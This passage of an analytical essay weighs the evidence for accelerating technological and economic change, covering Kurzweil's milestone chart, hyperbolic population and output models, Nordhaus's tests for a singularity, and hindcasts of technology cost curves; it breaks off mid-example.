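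The post shows algebraically that this habit is enough to produce Kurzweil's line. Suppose a list maker picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, which are evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each 90% of the earlier event's age. Any even logarithmic spacing keeps the ratio of one age to the next constant, so each gap is a constant fraction of the earlier event's age. When the blogger tested this proportionality on Modis's data, a straight line accounted for about 70% of the variation.

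Modis's canonical milestones are spaced quite evenly on a logarithmic timeline. In the version that Kurzweil plotted, 25 of the 26 gaps each take up between a third and three-quarters of the time then left until 2000. Some of this regularity must come from Modis's method, since he took one milestone from each logarithmic bucket.

The effect also appears with randomly chosen events. If equally important events happen at a constant rate, but the chance that a list maker remembers one is proportional to 1/age, the expected number of remembered events between ages a and b is proportional to ln(b/a). The list will on average include as many events from 10 to 100 years ago as from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, although the second period is a hundred times longer.

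Ten such events can be drawn by splitting the first fifty decimal digits of π into blocks of five and treating each block as a random number u between 0 and 1. Each event then falls 10,000 × u years ago in a list without forgetting, and 10 × 1,000^u years ago in a list with forgetting. The table gives all dates in years before the present.

| Event | Date without forgetting | Gap to next | Date with forgetting | Gap to next |
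|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,979 | 651 | 4,941 | 1,791 |
| 2 | 8,328 | 1,388 | 3,150 | 1,942 |
| 3 | 6,940 | 1,911 | 1,208 | 885 |
| 4 | 5,029 | 832 | 323 | 141 |
| 5 | 4,197 | 446 | 182 | 49 |
| 6 | 3,751 | 1,097 | 133 | 70 |
| 7 | 2,654 | 11 | 63 | 1 |
| 8 | 2,643 | 258 | 62 | 10 |
| 9 | 2,385 | 969 | 52 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,416 | – | 27 | – |

Without forgetting, the last three gaps average about a third the length of the first three, by chance, but with forgetting they average about 1/130 the length. Although nothing in this world accelerated, a historian who knew only the second list would conclude that history had sped up enormously.

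Some people who found accelerating patterns have raised this doubt themselves. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber described the intervals between breakthroughs in computer science as halving, from about two centuries to one and then to half a century. He expected another radical change by 2015 and convergence between 2030 and 2040, but asked whether the pattern was a by-product of how people remember the past. His follow-up essay, *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), suggests that history books may give equal space to exponentially longer periods as they go further back. He also chose quite different milestones from Kurzweil. He treated the moves from relays to tubes to transistors as predictable, incremental progress, while Kurzweil counts them as paradigm shifts.

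Modis concedes that fading memory alone could explain an exponential pattern. He recalls a woman telling him that Facebook was just as important as the internet, and wonders whether anyone will know what either was in a thousand years. But he argues that people are unlikely to forget the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for much forgetting. Even if few milestones have been forgotten, he may still overrate recent ones. Six milestones is also a small sample, and Modis added the latest within two years of its date.

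The list provides little evidence either way, because a world that really sped up could also produce it. Real acceleration might also have an ordinary cause. The blogger had argued earlier that population growth alone could explain the shrinking gaps of the last two thousand years, assuming a steady rate of two breakthroughs per century per billion people. Human population growth can't explain the earlier milestones in biology, and the blogger did not work out how much of the pattern each explanation covers.

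### Drawing the chart at another date

In The Technium, his online book in progress, the writer Kevin Kelly objected to the chart. He argued that any such graph puts the singularity at time zero, the day someone draws it, so take-off is always "just about now". A person drawing the chart centuries ago would therefore also have seen a singularity about to arrive.

Modis's list allows a rough check of Kelly's conclusion. To someone in 1500 who knew the milestones up to then, history would have seemed to be speeding up. The four gaps since the invention of agriculture were 6,093, 2,470, 997 and 901 years, and the Renaissance was 39 years in the past. In 1400, however, the latest milestone (the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests) was 840 years old, so history would have seemed to be at a long standstill unless the observer added something recent, such as gunpowder. Kelly's conclusion therefore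 holds for every date only if each generation fills in its own recent past, as the blog post says list makers do. A direct test would be to check whether the milestones in lists published in 1800 or 1900 also get closer together towards the publication date.

Blogger Kevin Drum criticized the same weakness in *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005). He noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the present, so he extended the line to the previous month. The extended line implied that major inventions should be arriving about once a week. Drum pointed out that if the line had been a law, the Singularity should have been imminent, not 40 years away.

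Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called this extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a straight line can be extended only when the time axis is linear, and even then only if the trend will not saturate. He said the milestone chart shows only that paradigm shifts have accelerated in the past. That is a reasonable answer to Drum, but it also means the "Countdown to Singularity" chart cannot support a forecast of 2045 or any other date.

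Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, nevertheless got a date from it. Andrey Korotayev, who studies very long-run history, measured time back from an unknown end date instead of from the present, and let the data choose that date. For the milestones that Kurzweil had taken from Modis, the best fit was

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − year)

This is a hyperbola, although Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential. After 1995, the formula implies further milestones around 2012, 2020 and 2024, which are as hard to score as Modis's. Korotayev thinks 2029 is more likely to mark an inflection point, after which change slows, than a burst of near-infinite progress.

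The end date also depends almost entirely on a handful of modern milestones, and judgments about the importance of modern events are the least settled. Moving the date from 2000 to 2029 lengthens the time back to the invention of writing by 0.6% and the time back to the Renaissance by 5%, but it lengthens the time back to the milestone of 1950 by 58%.

### Whether independent lists remove the bias

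Kurzweil's reply to the charge of picking points is that independent lists agree. Combining lists does remove errors that differ between them, such as a poor date for the origin of agriculture. It doesn't remove an error that they share. If each list has a shared bias b and an independent error with variance σ², the expected squared error of the average of n lists is

b² + σ²/n

With 15 lists, the second term falls to a fifteenth of its size for a single list, while the first does not change. In the invented world above, 15 forgetful list makers with ten events each would place an average of 50 events in each power of ten. Their combined list would follow Kurzweil's line more closely than any single list, even though history in that world did not accelerate.

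Kurzweil's lists may not be fully independent either. Modis admits that the other twelve lists influenced his own, and ChatGPT, which he later used as a source, was trained on human writing that includes many such lists.

Korotayev offers a much better case for independence. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled 20 turning points without knowing of Modis's work, and their reference lists share no sources. Panov's data give an end date of 2027, two years from the date that Modis's data give. Korotayev finds the agreement striking and takes it as evidence of a real regularity in the evolution of life and society.

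But the two men agree much less about the events. Korotayev found only one milestone with nearly the same name and date on both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. If history had a definite set of turning points, independent researchers should mostly have found the same ones. We would expect different events at similar spacing if both men were choosing events to fill a logarithmic timeline. However, the two lists alone can't rule out that many kinds of event speed up together, so that any sensible sample has the same spacing.

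A close fit is also partly automatic. The wait between an event and the next one can't be longer than the time from that event to the present, so no dot can lie above the chart's diagonal. If each wait is between 10% and 100% of that time, every dot is within one power of ten of the diagonal, on a chart that covers about nine powers of ten.

The agreement among the lists is also little evidence about modern technology. Apart from entries for the present, eight of the 13 lists in Modis's paper contain nothing from the last thousand years. They are mostly about galaxies, fossils and human ancestors.

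Some of these lists don't show steady acceleration. In a list from a 1991 symposium on the history of life, the entries from the first animals without backbones to flowering plants fall exactly 100 million years apart, from 600 million to 100 million years ago. A chart of human evolution lists 14 human ancestors and relatives over 4.4 million years, and eight of them belong to the older half of that period. Older fossils are generally harder to find, which should have made the pace seem to quicken. These lists cover biological evolution, so they aren't evidence that technology failed to accelerate. But the chart's makers were cataloguing a family tree rather than choosing the great events of all time, and their list shows no steady acceleration.

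## Population, economic output and research productivity

World population is easier to measure than technological milestones because it has a definite unit, so nobody has to judge how much each invention mattered. Scholars have estimated it back to prehistory. In November 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot used such estimates to make an unusually precise forecast of acceleration in their *Science* article "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

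The three collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbola to them:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Each doubling on the curve takes half the time left until the end date, so the doubling that began in 1960 should have taken about 34 years, the next one 17 and the one after that 8. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, reads the prediction of an infinite population as tongue in cheek, and the original article does include a joke that our descendants will not starve but be squeezed to death. The fit was serious, however, and the formula gives a population for every year.

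| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

In early October 2026, five weeks before doomsday, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people. The world has about 8.3 billion.

The forecast appeared to hold up well during its first three decades. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. Population had grown so fast because death rates had fallen quickly while birth rates stayed high. Roodman puts the peak growth rate at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula required only 1.7%.

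The formula's required rate passed 2.1% around 1980 and reached 5% in 2007, while actual growth was slowing. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) dates the start of the slowdown to about 1963, a little earlier than Roodman does. Birth rates fell as countries grew richer, and a formula in which growth depends only on the number of people cannot account for couples deciding to have fewer children. Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended a control mechanism to bring the average family down to just above two children, which is close to the present world average.

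They gave their date a margin of 5.5 years either way. The margin covers only the uncertainty in estimating the date from the data, assuming population keeps following a hyperbola. Even the late end of that range implies more than 13 billion people in 2020. They also argued that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so by 1960 the error should be down to about ten years. But all those imaginary forecasters lived before the change in birth rates, so their growing accuracy is not evidence that the pattern would survive it.

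### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for such curves and took the population series back a million years. His argument has two steps. More people have more ideas, and since one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it, technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population. And for most of history, better technology produced more people instead of richer ones, so population kept pace with technology. In its simplest form, with A for technology, N for population and constants g, c and m, the argument is

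(dA/dt)/A = gN and N = cA^m

Population then grows at the rate mgN. Because this rate is proportional to population, growth follows a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, very close to the 0.99 that von Foerster's group had found.

Output should accelerate along with population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) takes $400 per person a year as the subsistence income and finds that the surplus above it also grew hyperbolically, so world output rose roughly with the square of population. The model covers the years 1 to 1973, and ending in 1973 improves its fit a good deal. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* compares world output up to 2008 with a hyperbola that, by a quick calculation from its parameters, becomes infinite in 1979.

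Suppose ideas also become harder to find as technology advances. We can represent this by multiplying the right-hand side of the first equation by A^(−φ), with φ above 0, which makes the population growth rate proportional to N^(1 − φ/m). As long as φ is smaller than m, growth is still superexponential, but less steep.

A break in the second step does more damage, because once richer people have fewer children, better technology no longer produces more people. If population then grows at a steady rate n, technology settles into ordinary exponential growth at rate n/φ, and if population stops growing, technological growth slows. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, relies on this change in birth rates to reconcile the acceleration of world output over 10,000 years with the constant growth rate of income per head in the leading economies over the last 150.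 *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that models of this kind can accommodate the absence of acceleration since 1880. Davidson asks whether AI could restore the feedback loop. If machines could do research, more output would lead to more researchers regardless of birth rates.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson modeled the same long history as a few steady exponentials in succession. He found that a sum of four exponentials fits a two-million-year series of world output well. So does a combination of three modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry, with extra parameters for how far one mode can replace another. In that version, farming replaced hunting but industry worked alongside farming, which made the industrial revolution smoother than the transition to farming.

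His later essay *The Great Cycle Rule* gives round figures for the doubling times.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 250-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 67-fold |

If another mode sped growth up by one of these two factors, the economy would double every 22 or 82 days. In the 2000 paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he had expected the change sooner, within about 50 years, but with a longer doubling time of between one month and four years.

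Hanson also found that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred, which is eight or nine doublings. At 15 years each, these take 120 to 135 years. His 1998 account has the current mode starting in about 1900, so it would end between 2020 and 2035. Slower growth since the 1970s pushes that window later, and Hanson allowed for a century.

Three modes contain only two transitions, which is very little evidence for estimating the size or timing of the next speed-up. The model also has many parameters. A sum of four exponentials has eight, a starting level and a growth rate for each, so a good fit was to be expected and is little evidence of how well the model predicts. Stuart Armstrong later tested its predictions.

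In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman extended Hanson's reasoning by one growth mode. If the next mode doubles the economy in days or weeks, the mode after that should arrive within days and double it in seconds. Hanson's model therefore leads to something like a singularity, even though growth within each mode is exponential.

### Roodman's stochastic model

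Roodman, who worked for Open Philanthropy (a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving), wanted a model that allowed for chance events in history. He assembled a series for gross world product, the total output of the world, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (four million people at $400 each) and ends at $73.6 trillion.

In his model, output Y grows at the rate s · Y^B, with random shocks at every moment. When B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, with noise added. He estimated B at about 0.55, so each doubling takes on average about 68% as long as the one before. A shock such as the Black Death makes the economy smaller, which also slows later growth. Running the fitted model many times from the same start produces very different histories. In one of the first twenty runs, output became infinite by 3000 BCE, and in others it was still finite in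 5000 CE.

When Roodman's model starts from 10,000 BCE, its median year for infinite output is 1527. When it starts from 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range of plus or minus 16 years, and the probability that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69. Roodman does not believe that output can be infinite. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), contrasts this result with the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, and concludes that the world economy may be less stable than economists tend to assume.

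The 1 in 10^69 chance of no explosion is too low to use as a forecast because, as Roodman points out, it leaves out the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. It includes only the randomness of history and the uncertainty about the parameters. If there is even a 10% chance that the structure is wrong, and output would then stay finite, the chance of no explosion is 10%. The same omission made von Foerster's margin of error too narrow.

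The model has a basis in theory. Standard growth models treat output as the product of labour, capital, skills and technology. Robert Solow's model from the 1950s assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, which keeps growth steady. Roodman shows that growth speeds up if people invest part of output in technology, as they do in the other inputs. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of every input and produces one unit a year. Over a generation, investment doubles every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment is then four times as large, so over the next generation it adds four units to each input instead of one. Every input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36, after only quadrupling in the first generation.

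He also ran a version in which the economy uses up natural resources. In that version, output shot up and then collapsed, so past acceleration is compatible with a future that has no explosion, or only a brief one.

### How well the model predicted later data

Roodman's best test was a series of hindcasts. He fitted the model to the data up to 1700, simulated the years to 1820 and checked where actual output fell among the simulated paths. He repeated this for 14 dates between 1600 and 2019. If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly between the bottom and the top of the simulated range.

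Output in 1820, at $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions, and 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. If the model were correct, the chance of three consecutive results above the 90th percentile somewhere among the 14 dates would be about 1%. The last four results, all since 1990, were low. The nineteenth century therefore grew faster than the earlier trend implied, and recent decades have grown more slowly. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* claims that the Industrial Revolution did not affect the growth trajectory, but it compares curves by how closely they fit the whole series, and a curve can fit closely and still fail to predict later output.

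On the smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, output in 2026 is about $130 trillion in 1990 dollars and growing by more than 8% a year. Actual world output is about $90 trillion in the same dollars, already around 30% below the curve. It shrank in 2020 because of the pandemic, recovered in 2021 and has since grown by roughly 3% a year. Part of the shortfall is bad luck that no growth model could foresee, but most of it arises because the model derives growth from the size of the economy and does not directly use recent growth rates. With data up to 2019, its median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%, roughly double the normal rate. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* also reports a 50% probability that annual growth will reach 30% by 2043, which would require the growth rate to rise tenfold in 17 years.

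Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had made a looser forecast from the same kind of history in his essay *Hyperbolic growth*. He sketched a path on which the economy doubles between 2025 and 2035, again by 2040, then in two years, and then in one. The first doubling requires growth of about 7% a year. He added that he had little idea whether the acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075, so slow growth this decade wouldn't refute his forecast. A commenter quoted a calculation suggesting that the fastest growth may be in the past. World output had doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate had fallen from about 6% to 3.5%. Apart from brief fluctuations, the economy had never before grown more slowly after three doublings.

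### How much the ancient data can support

All these models need estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at several archaeological data sets, some based on radiocarbon dating, and found that the better-grounded ones were at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. The growth rate certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He thought a one-off transition explained the evidence at least as well.

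The older trend is sensitive to the population estimate used for the year 1. The historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones put world population that year at about 170 million, while the economist Angus Maddison put it at 231 million. The table combines each of these estimates, and a third figure 50% above the lower one, with populations of four million in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500.

| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time before the year 1 | Doubling time from 1 to 1500 |
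|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 231 million | 1,710 years | 1,710 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,040 years |

Growth accelerated if the first figure is right, stayed the same if Maddison's is, and slowed if the third is. The sources for most of the world outside Rome and China are too poor to rule out any of the three.

In his reply, Christiano accepted that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration, but he thought that discarding them removes evidence on both sides. He argued that growth in that period was slow enough to count against smooth acceleration too, so without those data people return to their prior beliefs. He also objected that the rival explanation, a history of three exponentials, has more parameters than a hyperbola and fits the years after 1500, the only period with decent data, very badly. He gave the radiocarbon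 results little weight because he doubted that the method can track changes in population growth while people are also changing how they live and what they leave behind.

Roodman objected partly to the definition Garfinkel used. Garfinkel had mainly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, which is the case B = 1. Any B above zero eventually leads to infinity, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55, so rejecting B = 1 settles whether Kremer was right but not whether B is above zero. Roodman also complained that most of the debate lacks a statistical model of the errors. Without one, every curve "fits" once enough error is allowed, and nobody can say how much better one curve is than another. But he conceded that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and that those episodes may all be over.

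The alternative Garfinkel found most likely was that growth in each earlier era stayed under some rough upper limit but was too irregular for any simple curve to describe, so he did not end up defending three clean exponentials. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had used the accelerating pattern in his arguments about AI. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he still called it a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

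Garfinkel's argument about the data is more convincing. Christiano is right that poor data don't favour the other side either, but a forecast of explosive growth based on a 12,000-year trend depends on that trend being real. It remains well established that growth went through one large acceleration, roughly between 1500 and the middle of the twentieth century, and then slowed.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

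In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of runaway growth in modern American data rather than ancient data. He reasoned that if computers were about to set off such growth, some signs of it should already be visible in modern economic statistics. He defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. A revised version of the paper appeared in an economics journal in 2021.

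In his model, everything depends on how easily information can replace other inputs such as labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. A simple economy shows how much it matters. Suppose that labour stays fixed at one unit, that labour and information capital carry equal weight, and that output starts at 1. If information capital then becomes a million times more productive, output rises to:

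| Elasticity of substitution | Output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 1.25 | 42,000 |

With an elasticity below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, and output has a ceiling however much computing power improves. At 0.5, the ceiling is twice the starting output. Above 1, information capital takes over production. Since the economy makes its own information capital, growth then speeds up without limit. Nordhaus simulated an elasticity of 1.25 with technology improving by 10% a year, and growth became extremely fast after about 70 years.

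He first tested whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on goods whose prices fall fast, which would raise total growth. He compared prices and spending for 89 categories of consumption since 1929 and found that spending tended to shift slightly away from such goods, which slows growth by perhaps 0.1% a year. The six information-technology categories did take a growing share as their prices fell, but they did not show a consistent pattern of elastic demand. The other six tests concern production.

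| Test | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity between capital and labour above 1? | About 1, with too much uncertainty to tell | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth rising? | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Is capital rising ever faster relative to output? | No, the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
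| Is information capital a growing share of all capital? | Yes, though the share of computers themselves fell in the latest period | Positive |
| Is there hidden productivity growth in industries that use computers? | No sign of it across industries | Negative |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth takes off when capital receives about 80% of income. For the two positive tests, he estimated when the trends would reach that point. At its recent pace, capital's share would reach it around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity is not near.

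The last test answers a common objection, raised by Hal Varian when he was Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus replied that if statisticians were undercounting improvements in computers, the industries that use those computers should show unexplained productivity gains. Those industries showed no such gains, at least up to 2014.

The dates are less reliable than the verdicts. Nordhaus extrapolated trends at their recent pace, but in his model capital accumulates ever faster as the singularity approaches, so if the model is right, the dates are probably too late. The rise in capital's share may also be unrelated to computers, since some economists attribute much of it to housing or measurement error. The first test, which is the most important, was inconclusive in 2017. Most published estimates of the elasticity are well below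 1, which would make a singularity impossible in this model unless future technology changes the elasticity. Machines that could do everything a worker does would change it, but past data cannot show whether such machines will be built.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, accepts the tests as evidence against a singularity soon. Its author would give less than a 50% probability to one by 2100 based on such economic arguments alone, while keeping a meaningful probability on an early date. That seems about right, because the tests lower the probability of a take-off that builds up gradually through the whole economy but would give little warning of one that begins in a single sector.

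### Research effort and research productivity

A technology can also keep improving at a constant rate if more and more people work on it. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working to improve it. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

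Moore's law is their best-known case. The number of transistors per chip grew by about 35% a year from the early 1970s to 2014, with no lasting change in pace. Over the same period, the number of researchers needed to sustain that growth rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to one-eighteenth of its starting level, or by almost 7% a year. The transistor count doubled every two years, and each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

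Those figures also suggest that growth would have slowed without the extra researchers. If research becomes harder in step with the number of transistors, as the steady decline implies, freezing the number of researchers at any point would have halved the growth rate in about 15 years, lengthening the doubling time from two years to four. Moore's law has therefore held steady partly because spending rose.

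Bloom and his co-authors also found falling research productivity in crop yields and medicine. Across the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2010s while productivity growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 41. The measure is imperfect because chip companies' research budgets pay for many things besides smaller transistors, and a larger research workforce may include less able people or more duplicated work. Correcting for these problems could shrink the 18-fold figure, but the corrections would have to be enormous to eliminate it.

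The finding agrees with an older claim. When Goetz objected in 2008 that steady progress on a single subject takes exponentially growing effort, he referred to the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who had argued this about science in the 1970s and 1980s. If F is the number of important results in a field and R is the total effort spent on it, the claim is

F = c · log R

If the first unit of progress takes ten times the starting effort, the second takes a hundred times and the third a thousand. Moore's law follows this pattern if each doubling counts as one unit of progress.

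Goetz allowed one exception, which is that knowledge does feed on itself when it keeps spreading into new subjects. A civilization could then keep accelerating by opening new fields faster than the old ones are exhausted. The figure for the whole American economy counts against this, because research productivity fell between the 1930s and the 2010s even with the new fields of that period included. None of this proves that acceleration is impossible. Roodman notes that the world's capacity to pay for research has also never been greater, and growth speeds up whenever that capacity rises faster than the difficulty of research. That has not happened in the leading economies since the middle of the twentieth century.

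Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a United States Navy research centre, concluded in 2005 that innovation per head had risen until about 1873 and then declined. He took more than 7,000 events from a published history of science and technology, counted them by decade and divided the counts by world population. American patents per head peaked in 1915. By his count, the world of 2005 produced about seven important innovations a year for every billion people, roughly the same rate as in 1600. He expected the rate to fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

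Kurzweil objected that the list was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. His objection is fair, but it applies equally to the milestone lists behind his own chart. The futurist John Smart argued that more and more innovation happens inside machines, where historians don't see it. A history published in 2004 will also leave out recent discoveries whose importance nobody has recognized yet. People usually overrate the recent past, which biases the list in the other direction, and no one knows which effect is larger.

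Dividing by population affects Huebner's result more than any of this. World population grew about twelvefold between 1600 and 2005, so the same rate per person in 2005 would mean about twelve times as many innovations a year. Huebner found a decline in innovations per person, much like falling research productivity, and the total pace of change could rise throughout that decline. Scoring his forecast for 2024 would require a new count by compilers with the same standards.

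### Productivity data up to 2026

Total factor productivity is the part of output that measured labour and capital don't explain, and economists often use it as a rough measure of technology. Its growth remained disappointing after Nordhaus's data ended. In the American private sector it grew by about 0.8% a year from 1987 to 2004 and by only 0.3% a year from 2004 to 2021, although computers improved enormously in both periods.

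*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) questions whether productivity grows exponentially. It compares the usual assumption, that productivity rises by a constant percentage, with the simpler one that it rises by a constant amount. Jones and his colleagues found strong evidence for the constant amount across countries and periods, even when they started by giving that model a low probability. The constant-amount model also made useful long-term forecasts, while the exponential model did not, and professional forecasters' predictions were in line with the constant-amount model.

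Linear and exponential models of productivity are easy to confuse over short periods. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 1 each year, it grows by 1% in the first year and reaches 150 after 50 years, when its growth rate has fallen to 0.67%. With constant growth of 1%, it reaches 164. The difference after half a century is less than 10%, which may be why economists took exponential growth for granted for so long. If Jones and his colleagues are right, even the weakest of the three claims about acceleration, that growth is exponential, is false for productivity in whole economies. Their result describes the past, and AI had very little effect on the data they used.

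Productivity figures for 2025 and 2026 alone could not overturn this. If annual growth varies by about 1.5 percentage points around its trend, a two-year average has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Even if AI raised the trend by a full point, which would be a historic change, two good years could easily be luck. The rise would reach two standard errors only after about nine years of data. Growth heading for Nordhaus's threshold of 20% would be visible much sooner, but world growth is still near 3%.

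## Cost and performance curves checked against later data

An economy produces one growth figure a year, so a change in its trend takes many years to detect. Individual technologies offer more evidence because there are so many of them. Researchers have collected yearly costs for dozens of products, from transistors to beer. Most of these series are short, but together they let researchers make thousands of forecasts from earlier data and check them against later data.

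Most such forecasts use one of two formulas. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. In its general form, Moore's law is the claim that the unit cost of a technology falls exponentially with time:

cost = c₀ · e^(μt)

Here c₀ is the starting cost, t is the number of years, and μ, the drift, is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost. With a drift of −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year and halves every seven years.

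The engineer Theodore Wright published the other formula in 1936, in a study of airplane costs. Wright's law is the claim that cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. If Q is cumulative production, then

cost = c₁ · Q^ω

When ω is −0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. If the 100th airplane costs $1,000, the 200th costs $800 and the 400th costs $640. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. People who apply his law to solar panels or memory chips, whose designs keep changing, go beyond his evidence.

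### Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested Moore's law on 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and household goods. They wrote it as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

In this equation y is the logarithm of the cost and n is a random shock with standard deviation K, the technology's volatility. Earlier researchers had usually fitted a straight line to the logarithms, which treats each year's deviation as temporary. In a random walk shocks persist, so if a shortage doubles the price this year, the next forecast starts from the doubled price rather than assuming a return to the old line.

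For each technology, Farmer and Lafond started at a past date and used only the previous six years of costs, which contain five yearly changes. They took the average change as the drift, projected it to every later year in the series, and recorded the errors. Then they moved forward a year and did it again. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

They also worked out how large the errors ought to be. If m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift and τ is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

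A = τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the random shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from getting the drift slightly wrong, since that mistake repeats every year of the forecast. More past data shrinks the second term but does nothing about the first. (The volatility is also an estimate, which makes the errors somewhat larger when m is small.)

Farmer and Lafond used this formula to put all the errors on one scale, dividing each error by its technology's estimated volatility and by √A. If the model is right, the scaled one-year error for transistors and the scaled twenty-year error for milk come from the same distribution. That distribution is Student's t with m − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with slightly heavy tails.

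The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Shocks were correlated from one year to the next, so a year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, and found that θ = 0.63 matched the size of the errors at nearly all horizons. To test the shape of the distribution, they simulated 10,000 data sets of the same size. Many of these were at least as far from the predicted curve as the real errors were with the correction, but without it the real errors were much too far away.

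This tests calibration because a predicted distribution implies how often costs should fall within any given range. For example, half should end up below the median forecast and 95% inside the 95% band. When the pooled errors follow the predicted distribution, costs fall within these ranges about as often as predicted. Goetz had asked for a model with ranges of reasonable values and some validation, and this model meets that request for the cost of established technologies.

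Farmer and Lafond chose θ to match the errors they were trying to explain, although a single value could not have matched the errors at twenty horizons if the formula had been badly wrong. Estimates from the individual series gave a lower value, about 0.25, but the test rejected it. The series were too short to estimate a separate θ for each technology, and Farmer and Lafond suspect that the true values differ. The bands are therefore calibrated for the whole collection and may be too narrow or too wide for a particular product.

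### A worked example

For a technology with a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and 20 yearly changes on record, the central forecast ten years ahead is e^(−1), or 37% of today's cost. Without the correction, A is 10 + 100/20 = 15. The 95% limits of Student's t with 19 degrees of freedom are ±2.09, so the band extends 2.09 × 0.15 × √15 = 1.22 on either side of the central forecast on the logarithmic scale. This is a factor of 3.4 in each direction, so the band runs from 11% to 124% of today's cost.

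The correction replaces A with

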